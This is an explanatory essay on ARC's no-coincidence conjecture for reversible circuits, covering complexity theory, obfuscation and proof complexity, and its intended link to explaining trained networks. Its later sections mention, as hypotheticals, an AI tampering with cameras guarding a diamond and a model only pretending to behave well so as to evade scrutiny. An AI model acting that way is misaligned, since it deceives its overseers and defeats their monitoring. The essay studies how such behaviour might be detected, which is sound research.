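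$$p_1+p_2+p_3 = 1,\qquad p_1+2p_2+3p_3 = \tfrac32,\qquad \tfrac23(p_1+p_2) = \tfrac12.$$

The only solution is $p_1 = 3/4$, $p_2 = 0$ and $p_3 = 1/4$, so almost every clause must contain an odd number of true terms.

The other part of the certificate is a list of small groups of clauses in which every variable appears an even number of times. If we add up the true terms in such a group, the variables cancel, so the pattern of negations alone decides whether the total is odd or even. In about half of these groups, this parity rules out an odd number of true terms in every clause, so any satisfying assignment must give at least one clause in the group exactly two true terms. A long enough list of groups with little overlap proves that there would be too many such clauses, so no assignment can satisfy the formula.

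No satisfiable formula has one of these certificates, but some unsatisfiable formulas may also lack one, as long as they are rare. By contrast, ARC's verifier may accept rare circuits without P, but every circuit with P must have advice that the verifier accepts.

| Claim | Must accept | May wrongly accept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP = coNP | every circuit with P | nothing | open |
| ARC's conjecture | every circuit with P | 1% of random circuits | open |
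| Certificates for dense random 3-SAT | almost every random formula | nothing | proved |

The conjecture also differs from NP = coNP in where the coincidence lies. We expect a random formula with many clauses to be unsatisfiable, so a satisfiable one would be the surprise. With a thousand variables and ten thousand clauses, the chance of that is below $10^{-278}$. But every satisfiable formula has an obvious certificate, an assignment that satisfies it, so a no-coincidence statement about satisfiable formulas would be trivially true. ARC's property is difficult because its surprising case has no known certificate.

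The 2006 theorem shows that certificates can exist for typical members of a family even if NP ≠ coNP. However, it does not apply to the rare and specially designed circuits on which the truth of ARC's conjecture depends.

### What the new satisfiability algorithms change

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The algorithms of October 2026 refuted it. They are deterministic, and they count the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists, as Anthropic notes of its own. Applied to a formula that encodes "this input breaks P", such an algorithm would return the exact number of bad inputs. If there were none, a record of the run would prove it.

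The refutation also rules out a stronger version of NP ≠ coNP. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and colleagues proposed that, when clauses are allowed to be long enough, checking a certificate of unsatisfiability cannot be much faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments. This hypothesis had made the difference between NP and coNP look as large as it could be. But the new algorithms need much less time than that for every fixed clause length, and the record of a run is a certificate.

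For NP to equal coNP, certificates would still have to shrink from $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$ to polynomial size. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the exponent in the new running time, $n^{1-o(1)}$, eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$ below the first, such as $n^{0.99}$. They propose returning to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability for inputs of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) also notes that the new algorithms do not save a fixed power of the formula's size.

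For ARC's circuits, the new algorithms don't even improve on brute force. To ask whether a circuit lacks P, one can give every gate's output bits their own variables and write a fixed number of clauses for each gate. A standard circuit has $n^3$ gates with three output bits each, so the formula has about $N = 3n^3$ variables. Ignoring constants, the new exponent is

$$\frac{N \log\log N}{\sqrt{\log N}}.$$

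At $n = 100$, $N$ is three million and this expression is about 2.9 million. Brute force tries $2^{2n}$ inputs, so its exponent is only 200. The gap widens as $n$ grows, because the new algorithms' exponent grows almost as fast as $n^3$ and the brute-force exponent only as $2n$. To match brute force, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from order $N$ to order $N^{1/3}$, but the new algorithms divide it by less than $\log N$.

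The new algorithms can have an advantage only when a circuit has hardly more gates than wires. The number of variables in the formula is then proportional to $n$, and the running time is $2^{o(n)}$. ARC's conjecture also covers such circuits, but once they are padded to the standard shape with gates that do nothing, the gate-count test accepts them without examining them.

It is not known whether any algorithm substantially beats brute force on circuits in general. The question is open even for formulas whose clauses can have any length, which are a simple type of circuit. Brunner and colleagues list as open the hypothesis that no algorithm for these formulas takes time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ times a polynomial in the number of clauses.

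Anthropic's algorithm, like OpenAI's, begins to help only at sizes far beyond practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares the algorithm's bound with those of the best older methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's improvements lower the size at which the algorithm's bound becomes better than the older ones from $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates that this happens at $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables.

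Majdoddin also asks whether a similar algorithm could do much better. He defines a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and proves that, for one natural family within it, the exponent cannot be reduced to $n^c$ for any constant $c < 1$. Polynomial certificates would require a far smaller exponent than that, so this approach seems unlikely to lead to NP = coNP.

NP versus coNP remains open as of early December 2026, and Brunner and colleagues, writing after the refutations, still use P ≠ NP as a working assumption. ARC's conjecture must be true if NP = coNP, so if the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis makes anyone less sure that the two classes differ, it should also make them more confident in the conjecture.

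## Whether cryptography can create structure with no short explanation

Cryptography is the obvious place to look for a counterexample to ARC's conjecture, because ciphers make messages look like noise and obfuscators make readable programs unreadable. The conjecture would be false if someone could build circuits with property P and hide the reason they have it so well that no advice string could reveal it.

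### Seeds as advice

A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a string that looks random to efficient tests. Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, point out that a test that may guess can tell these strings from random ones. The test guesses a seed, runs the generator and accepts if the result matches the string it was given. Some guess succeeds for every output of the generator. If the generator adds a single bit to its seed, at most half of all strings of that length are outputs, and no guess succeeds for the rest. ARC's verifier has the same power, because its advice string can supply the correct guess.

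Suppose that a cryptographer has an efficient algorithm $G$ that turns random seeds into circuits with P. A verifier can treat its advice as a seed, run $G$ on it and accept the input circuit if it matches the output. This verifier never wrongly accepts a circuit, since every output of $G$ has P, and adding the same test to any other verifier creates no new errors. The circuits from $G$ therefore cannot refute the conjecture, however random they look and even if nobody has proved that they have P.

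Circuits whose behaviour conceals P are easy to build. Let $A$ and $B$ be circuits that each send every string ending in $n$ zeros to a string ending in $n$ zeros. Since both are permutations, they also send every string that doesn't end in $n$ zeros to one that doesn't. The combined circuit runs $A$, then applies a NOT gate to every wire, then runs $B$. An input ending in $n$ zeros still ends in $n$ zeros after $A$, ends in $n$ ones after the NOT gates, and cannot end in $n$ zeros after $B$. So the combined circuit has P.

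$A$ and $B$ can scramble their inputs in complicated ways, using any gates that change only the first $2n$ bits and Toffoli gates that flip one of the last $n$ bits only when another of those bits is 1. If the scrambling is good enough, running the circuit reveals nothing odd, because even without P only about one relevant input in $2^n$ would give an output ending in zeros. But the explanation is only a few lines long, and a verifier can check it gate by gate.

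If someone could also make the gates of such circuits look random, every verifier would need advice. An efficient algorithm that accepted all of the disguised circuits without advice would also have to accept nearly all random circuits, because otherwise it could tell the two kinds apart. This kind of cryptography would not show that advice can fail.

### Disguising a circuit by rewriting it

One way to hide the joins between $A$, the NOT gates and $B$ is to rewrite the circuit in small steps. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which each step replaces a few consecutive gates with the same number of different gates that compute the same permutation. After enough steps, every original gate may have been replaced.

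The record of these steps is a proof that the final circuit has P. Three consecutive gates touch at most nine wires, so a verifier can check a replacement by trying all 512 inputs. The verifier starts from the original circuit, replays every step and confirms that the result is the disguised circuit. For a circuit with a million gates on 300 wires, recording the position and the three new gates for one step takes about 130 bits. A record of ten million steps would fill about 165 megabytes, which is long but far shorter than a table of $2^{200}$ inputs.

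Rewriting cannot link every pair of circuits in this way. Chamon and colleagues give the example of a rule that only swaps neighbouring gates whose order doesn't matter. This rule never changes how many gates of each type there are, so it cannot connect two equivalent circuits made from different gates. Unless NP = coNP, richer rules also fail to connect some equivalent circuits of the same size in a polynomial number of local steps. If they always succeeded, the list of steps would be a short certificate of equivalence. Jordan proved that deciding equivalence is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would then have short certificates.

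So there may be circuits that compute the same function as an obviously structured circuit even though no short chain of rewrites connects the two. If there is still no short chain when each rewrite may change slightly more gates, then the pair also has no short proof of equivalence in a standard system of propositional logic. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, show how to turn any short proof that two circuits are equivalent into a polynomial number of intermediate circuits. Each differs from the next in only a logarithmic number of gates, so a verifier can check each step by brute force.

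These unreachable circuits are better candidates for counterexamples than any circuit produced by rewriting, because whoever does the rewriting can record the steps as a proof. But the lack of a chain of rewriting steps rules out only that type of proof. ARC's verifier could still accept such a circuit because of some other unusual feature.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

In cryptography, an indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that disguises a circuit by rewriting it. The definition in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) requires that the new circuit always compute the same function as the old one. It also requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

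The Alignment Research Center describes such obfuscation as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behaviour. This description is stronger than the definition, and obfuscation that strong is impossible in general. *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, notes in its history of the field that some programs, in any runnable form, reveal more than one could learn by feeding them inputs. It also describes explicit attacks on many early proposals for the weaker kind of obfuscator.

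*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) put obfuscation on firmer foundations by constructing an obfuscator for all polynomial-size circuits from four hardness assumptions. Two concern solving linear equations whose answers contain random errors, one concerns a type of algebraic group that cryptographers already used, and the fourth is that there is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits.

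Even a perfectly secure obfuscator would not refute the conjecture. Suppose a circuit $C$ has P and some advice $\pi$ explains why. The obfuscator uses a string of random bits $r$ to turn $C$ into $C'$. The advice for $C'$ can consist of $C$, $r$ and $\pi$. The verifier runs the obfuscator on $C$ with $r$, checks that the result is $C'$, and then checks $\pi$. Since the obfuscator doesn't change the function that a circuit computes, $C'$ has P whenever $C$ does.

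The obfuscator's security limits what someone can discover about $C'$ in polynomial time without help, but not what advice they could be given. The conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires only that suitable advice exists. The limit on discovery still matters a great deal to anyone who has only the finished circuit, and ARC hopes to avoid it in neural networks by watching the training process.

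### Local mixing

Most obfuscators produce ordinary circuits, but ARC's conjecture concerns reversible ones. Canetti and colleagues work directly with reversible circuits, made of gates that flip one bit depending on two others. They propose to obfuscate a circuit by making random local changes that preserve its function, hoping that together these changes will erase its structure, much as collisions between molecules erase the initial arrangement of a gas. The number of wires stays the same, while the number of gates grows from $m$ to a constant times $\kappa m$, where $\kappa$ sets the level of security.

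Their scheme has two parts, with different degrees of support. The first obfuscates random circuits of limited length by making local changes, and they offer only informal arguments that it is secure. The second turns any secure obfuscator for random circuits into one for all circuits. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) summarises the second part, which hides each gate among random-looking circuits that together do nothing, then joins neighbouring pieces by obfuscating again across their boundaries.

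The proof for this second part needs a new assumption, split-circuit pseudorandomness. It concerns a circuit $C$, split into $C_1$ followed by $C_2$, and a random circuit $R$. The construction replaces $C_1$ followed by $R$ with a long random circuit that computes the same function, and does the same for $R$ run backwards followed by $C_2$. The two long circuits joined together compute the same function as $C$, because $R$ and its reverse cancel. The assumption is that no efficient test can distinguish the joined circuit from a single random circuit of the same length that computes the same function as $C$.

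Nobody knows how to sample these random equivalent circuits efficiently, so Canetti and colleagues warn that the assumption might be false without anyone being able to show it. The 2026 paper on quantum circuits relies on local mixing as one route to quantum obfuscation, but gives no concrete scheme that meets the assumptions.

If local mixing works, it could produce circuits with P whose gates and outputs both look random. The rewriting argument would still apply, because the obfuscator makes a polynomial number of local changes, and a list of them proves that the mixed circuit has P.

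### What a refutation has to show

The circuits that a verifier can accept form a set in NP. Refuting the conjecture therefore requires showing that every NP set containing all circuits with P also contains more than 1% of random circuits at infinitely many sizes.

The same requirement can be stated in a way that is easier to compare with cryptography: if the conjecture is false, then for any coNP property that at least 99% of random circuits have at every large size, there are infinitely many sizes at which some circuits with P have it too. One such property is that no fast program appreciably shorter than the circuit prints it, which means the circuit fails the compression test described earlier. Another is that the numbers of gates of each type are close to their averages.

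No efficient generator that stretches its seed by more than a few bits can produce strings with every coNP property that nearly all random strings have. One such property is "no seed produces this string", which is false of every output of the generator. In 1997, Steven Rudich proposed two kinds of generator that resist tests that can guess, but he had to restrict what the tests may do.

Tzameret and Zhang give the definitions. Let $G$ turn $n$-bit seeds $x$ into longer strings, and let $D$ be a test that may guess. $G$ is a super-bits generator if no $D$ of size $s$ below about $2^{n^\varepsilon}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, achieves

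$$\Pr_y[D(y)=1] - \Pr_x[D(G(x))=1] \ge \frac{1}{s},$$

where $y$ is a random string of the same length as the outputs. For a demi-bits generator, the test also has to reject every output, so that

$$\Pr_y[D(y)=1] \ge \frac{1}{s} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x[D(G(x))=1] = 0.$$

Breaking a generator in this stricter sense is harder, so every super-bits generator is also a demi-bits generator. Nobody has proved that either kind of generator exists. Rudich conjectured that one could build a super-bits generator from the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

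Both definitions require the test to accept random strings and reject the generator's outputs, so a correct guess has to certify that a string is random. If the test instead had to accept outputs and reject random strings, guessing the seed would break every generator. ARC's verifier has this reversed task, because it must accept structured circuits and reject random ones, so Rudich's generators offer no protection against it.

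Circuits with P also fail the test that Rudich's definitions do cover. Let $D$ guess an input that breaks P and accept if the guess is right. $D$ rejects every circuit with P and accepts every circuit without it, which for large $n$ includes all but a fraction of about $2^{-n}$ of random circuits. So a generator that produces only circuits with P cannot be a demi-bits generator.

### Proof complexity generators

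A related idea from the study of proof length is the proof complexity generator. This is a map $G$ from short strings to longer ones for which a given proof system has no short proof of "$y$ is not an output of $G$" for any $y$. For example, $G$ could turn the description of a small circuit into the table of its outputs on all inputs. Proving that a table is not an output of this $G$ means proving that no small circuit computes it, which complexity theorists find extremely difficult. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) compares proof complexity generators with demi-bits generators, which can have short proofs for a few strings $y$ but not for a noticeable fraction of them.

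*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) gives a short way to get from ruling out most short proofs to ruling out all of them, though ruling out all of them seems much harder. The construction uses a demi-bits generator $G$ and a family of hash functions that shorten its outputs to $m$ bits, with $m$ larger than the seed length and less than a tenth of the output length. The paper shows that for some hash function $h$ in the family, the map $x \mapsto h(G(x))$ is a proof complexity generator.

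Suppose instead that for every $h$, some string $y_h$ outside the range of the shortened map had a short proof that it lies outside. Given a long string $z$, a test could guess $h$, $y_h$ and the proof, check the proof, and accept if $h(z) = y_h$. If $z$ is an output of $G$, then $h(z)$ is an output of the shortened map and cannot equal $y_h$. If $z$ is random, some hash function $h$ almost certainly satisfies $h(z) = y_h$, because the family contains far more functions than there are $m$-bit strings. The test would accept most random strings and no outputs of $G$, so $G$ would not be a demi-bits generator.

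Li and colleagues later showed that hashing is unnecessary. Keeping a random selection of a demi-bits generator's output bits produces a proof complexity generator, with a probability that does not shrink as the generator grows.

Two well-known conjectures claim more. The first, by Alexander Razborov, concerns the Nisan–Wigderson generator, which computes each output bit by applying the same hard function to a different small group of seed bits, with little overlap between groups. Razborov conjectured that if the function is hard enough and lies in both NP and coNP, then Extended Frege, a strong version of textbook propositional logic, has no short proofs that strings lie outside the generator's range. According to *On the computational complexity of finding hard tautologies* (Krajíček, 2012), Ján Pich proved the same statement for a class of weaker proof systems.

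Krajíček's own conjecture is that a single generator is hard for all proof systems. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (2026) gives an equivalent form: the generator's range contains a member of every infinite set in NP. If the range missed some infinite NP set, a certificate that a string belongs to that set would prove that the string is not an output.

Such a generator would yield circuits that have P but no short proof of it. "No seed produces $y$" means that a certain circuit is unsatisfiable, and the construction that makes P coNP-hard turns that circuit into a reversible one with P. But ARC's verifier does not need a proof, and the gate-count test accepts every circuit from this construction. Unlike the checkers in Krajíček's conjecture, which never accept a false statement, ARC's verifier may accept some circuits without P, as long as such errors are rare among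 random circuits.

| Claim | Test with guessing that it rules out |
|---|---|
| $G$ is a super-bits generator | accepts random strings noticeably more often than outputs of $G$ |
| $G$ is a demi-bits generator | accepts a noticeable share of random strings and no outputs of $G$ |
| $G$ defeats all proof systems | accepts infinitely many strings, none of them outputs of $G$ |
| ARC's conjecture is false | accepts every circuit with P and at most 1% of random circuits |

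Krajíček (2026), in *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators*, considers a proof that at least one of several formulas is true, where no two formulas share a variable. At least one of the formulas must then be true under every assignment, and the task is to find one. Krajíček hypothesizes that for some strong proof system, no efficient student can find such a formula with a constant number of corrections from an all-knowing teacher. This hypothesis follows from the existence of hard one-way permutations. He proves that it implies NP ≠ coNP, given a further unproven assumption from mathematical logic. Even a proof that NP ≠ coNP would leave ARC's conjecture open.

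### Counterexamples that nobody can construct

One commenter doubted that anyone could exhibit a counterexample, because a proof can serve as advice much as a seed can. Suppose an efficient algorithm produces an infinite family of circuits and a single proof shows that they all have P. The advice for each circuit can then contain the algorithm, its input and the proof. A verifier can check the proof, run the algorithm and compare its output with the circuit. If the proof uses a true but unproved cryptographic assumption, the verifier can have that assumption built in as an axiom.

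Unlike the verifier built for a single generator $G$, this one can handle many families, because the proof specifies which algorithms it can rely on. But it must run within one fixed polynomial time bound, and different constructions may need different polynomials. Someone could combine slower and slower constructions as $n$ grows, so that the time needed to generate the resulting family eventually exceeded every polynomial. Each circuit would provably have P, but a polynomial-time verifier could not confirm that the circuit came from the family. The commenter's argument therefore rules out only counterexamples that an efficient algorithm can produce.

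This argument does not apply to the refutation that Neyman described in reply, which shows that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying that circuit. There would be no family for an advice string to describe, and no proof about a particular family to reuse.

Krajíček's 2012 paper suggests that finding a missed case can be infeasible. He considers a circuit that supposedly recognises, with the help of advice, exactly those formulas of length $k$ that are always true. The task is to find a formula that the circuit wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. If one-way permutations with exponential security exist, no algorithm running in time $2^{O(k)}$ can always do this. The result is about checkers that must make no mistakes, so it does not directly apply to ARC's verifier.

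Cryptographers already use facts that nobody can prove. *Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) constructs proofs that reveal almost nothing beyond the truth of what they prove, although a classical theorem rules out a fully secret version of such proofs. In a talk on this work, Ilango explains the idea with a system that is insecure but cannot be proved insecure, so it is secure for nearly all practical purposes. A circuit that had P but no short proof of it would be similar, because anyone who relied on proofs would have to treat P as unsettled.

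A non-constructive refutation could be a translation that turns every unsatisfiable formula into a circuit with P and every satisfiable one into a circuit that ARC's verifier usually rejects, as it does random circuits. A working verifier would then give every unsatisfiable formula a short, reliable certificate of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

A verifier could accept any circuit for which the advice gives a formula and the random choices that produce it. To defeat this verifier, the translation's outputs must include more than 1% of all standard circuits, so at $n = 100$ the formula and the random choices together need about 27.9 million bits. The mostly random circuits with a small hidden formula, described earlier, make up only about one circuit in $2^{61{,}000}$.

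## Whether the reasoning carries over to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center started with trained networks. Their loss is surprisingly low, and the Center infers that some structure in the weights must cause this.

Hilton's counting rule gives an idea of how surprising the low loss is. Suppose a language model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, and its training text has 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. The usual loss is the number of bits per token that one would need to record the text with the help of the model's predictions. Uniform guessing gives $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits. If training reduces this to 4 bits, the model saves 232 billion bits over the whole text. For predictions unrelated to the text, the chance of saving $B$ bits is at most $2^{-B}$. The number of weight settings expected to do this well by luck is therefore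 at most

$$2^{16\text{ billion}} \times 2^{-232\text{ billion}} = 2^{-216\text{ billion}}.$$

With only one billion tokens, the saving would be 11.6 billion bits, which is less than the weights can hold. We could then no longer rule out by counting that some settings of the weights fit the text by luck, and training searches for settings that fit. The inference is therefore safest when the text is much larger than the network.

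Even then, as with copied bits in circuits, very simple structure can beat the chance estimate. For example, a model that ignores the preceding words and always favours common ones does far better than chance. So the calculation supports the claim that the weights contain structure related to the text, but not that this structure accounts for all of the low loss, which ARC wants to explain in full.

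In *returning to arc*, Christiano defends the larger claim by appealing to experience. Simulated billiard balls might favour one side of a table when someone expected them to spread evenly, or a search algorithm might succeed 99% of the time instead of the expected 1%. He says people have eventually understood essentially every such surprise, and that neural networks differ from these systems only in being more complex. But people found those surprises by hand, whereas gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that lowers a network's loss, may find structures of a kind nobody has ever had to explain.

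### What ARC would do with explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use explanations to estimate how often a model fails in ways too rare to show up in tests. It gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of about $10^{-18}$. Estimating this takes about three million runs of the model, whereas observing the catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ runs.

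Another proposed use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that look good but that the model produced in an unusual way. For example, if an AI guards a diamond and the cameras show it in place, the diamond may be safe, or the AI may have tampered with the cameras. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center said it had mostly set this work aside for now, because nobody had managed to state the idea as a well-defined conjecture.

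ARC's method would produce numbers, not descriptions of a model's motives. When a commenter asked about chess programs, Christiano replied that the method would estimate a lower chance of winning in games where the model is not trying to win, but would never output the statement that the model is not trying.

ARC says it might lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable, and change its research direction, if the circuit conjecture proved false. It makes an exception for a refutation that depends on a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

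### A conjecture about transformers

A commenter on ARC's post suggested that ARC should aim to show that its conjecture implies the result it wants about networks, and sketched what that result might be. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Take a computable process that generates random text with significantly lower entropy than uniformly random text, so that there is something to predict. A transformer $T$ has the property $P(T)$ if its average loss in predicting this process is low. The conjecture is that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier $V$ such that:

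- for every $T$ with $P(T)$, some advice string $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V(T,\pi)=1$;
- for 99% of transformers $T$, no $\pi$ makes $V(T,\pi)=1$.

The sketch does not specify how low the loss must be or how to draw a random transformer.

The commenter added that a verifier could not succeed by ignoring the advice and testing $T$ on a few inputs. $P(T)$ concerns the average loss, so a few bad predictions do not disprove it. A transformer might do badly on exactly the texts $V$ tests but well on almost everything else, and $V$ would still have to accept it.

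However, this works only against short tests. Cap the loss on each text and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. For any one transformer, the chance that the average over $m$ random texts is wrong by more than $\delta$ is at most $2e^{-2m\delta^2}$. There are $2^s$ transformers with $s$ bits of weights, so once

$$m > \frac{(s+1)\ln 2}{2\delta^2},$$

some list of $m$ texts gives nearly the right average for all of them. For a million 16-bit weights and $\delta = 0.05$, about 2.2 billion texts are enough. That is a long list, but its length is polynomial, and no transformer of that size can do badly on the list while doing well overall.

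The verifier would still have to produce a suitable list without random choices. Nobody has proved that this is always possible, but most complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can replace efficient randomised ones. If they are right, the text process is efficient, and random transformers do clearly worse than the threshold, then the transformer conjecture is true even without advice. It would be true for the same uninteresting reason as ARC's first draft of its circuit conjecture.

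Property P avoids this problem because a typical random circuit violates it on only about one relevant input in $2^n$, too few for sampling to detect. The nearest equivalent for networks, and one closer to what ARC wants to know, is the absence of rare failures, such as never producing a catastrophic output. Sampling cannot establish that either. But a network with random weights outputs gibberish, which is rarely catastrophic, so the absence of catastrophes is unsurprising and the no-coincidence principle does not apply. Low loss is surprising, but sampling can detect it, and nobody in these discussions has proposed a property of networks that, like P, is both surprising and impossible to establish by sampling.

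### Facts that are not in the network

Whether a circuit has P depends only on its gates, but a language model's loss also depends on the text it predicts, which comes from the world. The Alignment Research Center accepts that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask it for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so someone has to measure these frequencies.

Much of a model's knowledge consists of what ARC calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack". These words go together because of American political history, and the weights contain only a trace of that history.

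Another commenter on ARC's post asked whether a lookup table could count as an explanation of low loss. The network might have stored a compressed version of its training data, full of special cases, and answer by interpolating between the entries. The commenter suspected that this was roughly true, because predicting text mostly takes knowledge rather than anything like intelligence. If so, ARC's explanation would be correct but unhelpful for safety, since it would not show whether the stored rules could combine in dangerous ways.

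ARC replied that its best guess at the time was that an explanation would be something like a model of the distribution of the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes. Such a model would include the learned fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", just as the network does. ARC added that its picture was incomplete and that it could not yet answer some obvious further questions.

The billion-weight model above cannot store its text as a literal table, because the 20 billion tokens would take up 312 billion bits, about twenty times what the weights can hold. The model must store regularities that it can use many times, and a list of these would legitimately explain its low loss. But the list would explain the loss only on text where the same regularities hold. ARC also wants to predict what a model will do when its inputs change, which requires knowing what the network computes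 from the stored facts.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. In objections published in 2025, he called the no-coincidence principle the cornerstone of those plans and considered it dubious but possible.

Matolcsi's most worrying potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of $+1$s and $-1$s with that many rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. A naive estimate that treats the pairs of rows as independent predicts only about $10^{-23}$ such tables with 20 rows, yet they exist. Algebraic constructions explain the known tables of that size, but not why there should be one at every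 multiple of 4. Matolcsi thought ARC was committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed.

Matolcsi was more worried about empirical regularities. An explanation of a model has to take some facts as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack". But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation is useless, because it would fit just as well if the model were only pretending. He knew of no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

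ARC planned at the time to use an optimisation process with a limited computing budget, which would explain the most important behaviour first. Matolcsi saw no way to define "important". Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A better explanation would connect the two facts. A process that searched for such connections could use up its budget on physics that the model never learned, before it reached anything about deception.

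In the discussion, a defender of the plan pointed out that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent lowers the loss without anyone specifying which facts the model should memorise and which it should derive from others, and the search for explanations might inherit those choices. The reply was that training only has to find whatever predicts well, whereas the search for explanations must also reliably expose scheming, even when doing so does not affect the model's performance or simplify the explanation.

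A related difficulty is that a model's success may depend on agents and tools outside it, such as people, a search engine or a Python interpreter, which no analysis of its weights can fully explain. People usually explain such things by goals. For example, a shop has food because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. If the same kind of explanation is accepted for the AI guarding the diamond, then "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether or not the AI has tampered with the cameras.

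One ARC researcher first answered that a formal theory of explanations would be valuable even without these applications. He later conceded that any realistic application to alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. He still thought it would be easier to develop the theory first.

In 2026 ARC gave a bolder answer. It no longer accepts any logical fact without an explanation. In 2025 it had been prepared to accept, as something a model simply learned, that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. It now expects to derive, from the rules and the networks involved, how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of beating a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing games. It still takes facts as given only when they concern an unknown source of data. ARC now wants a single explanation of everything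 the network has learned, rather than explanations of chosen behaviours, and plans to handle unstructured details with extra computing time.

ARC's rule for the remaining facts about the world is to prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" corresponds to a tiny part of a model's weights, but the claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the whole model, so a method that prefers simple facts should not assume it. ARC also argues that learning about the world by sampling is safe because the world, unlike a model's weights, has not gone through a training process that rewards looking good to people. This argument is less convincing when the data include text written by other AI models, because those models have gone through such training.

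These replies answer Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line more clearly than ARC did in 2025, but they make the task harder because, as ARC points out, it can no longer treat purely computational behaviour that it fails to explain as an empirical regularity. The evidence so far is limited. When Matolcsi left, ARC was trying to explain small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task that involves no facts about the world. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and Matolcsi had put the chance of the full plan working at about zero.

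### Vaintrob's case against a universal theory

Dmitry Vaintrob, who helped extend ARC's result about triangles, spent about three months at ARC and came away thinking its central idea was confused. ARC wanted a single language for logical proofs and statistical estimates, and he saw no reason the two should belong together.

In *steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025) he withdrew that criticism, because he had seen from the no-coincidence principle where they meet. Suppose a circuit with five output bits never outputs 00000. The reason might be statistical. If the last output bit depends on only three input bits, it has eight cases to cover, and the chance that it is 1 in all of them is a plausible 1 in 256. The reason might also be logical, for example if part of the circuit searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and outputs 00000 only if it finds one. A complete account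 of why circuits have this property would need both kinds of reason, sometimes for the same circuit.

Vaintrob still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable. Some true statements can't be proved in a given formal system, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key, although the key could serve as advice. He recommends working less on universal questions and more on particular systems with particular assumptions.

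Vaintrob made a similar criticism of ARC's overview of its research, which made a general theory of explanation the foundation for everything else. He saw little evidence that presuming independence is the natural way to describe what networks learn. He asked which parts of an image-generating network should be treated as independent to explain the random texture of a cat's fur, and said ARC didn't even have a guess. He compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata. In his view, successful theories in physics came from studying particular systems and relied on assumptions that survive small changes, whereas ARC was trying to assume almost nothing.

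Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and did not claim to have fully rebutted it. He defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation but agreed that ARC had focused too much on one specific version of it. He added that ARC's work was becoming less specific and that it was testing its ideas on toy systems.

ARC's work in 2026 partly follows Vaintrob's advice, since ARC develops estimation methods for one type of network at a time and says it still learns something important from each new type. But it also seeks a universal theory. Christiano wants methods that capture everything a network of any size has learned, and is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training.

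### What a proof about circuits would support

A proof of the circuit conjecture would strengthen the first step of ARC's argument. It would show that, in one rich setting, every circuit with an outrageous property has a feature that a short string can identify and that most random circuits lack. It would then be more reasonable to expect the same of networks, but only by analogy, because there is no known way to derive a statement about low loss from the conjecture.

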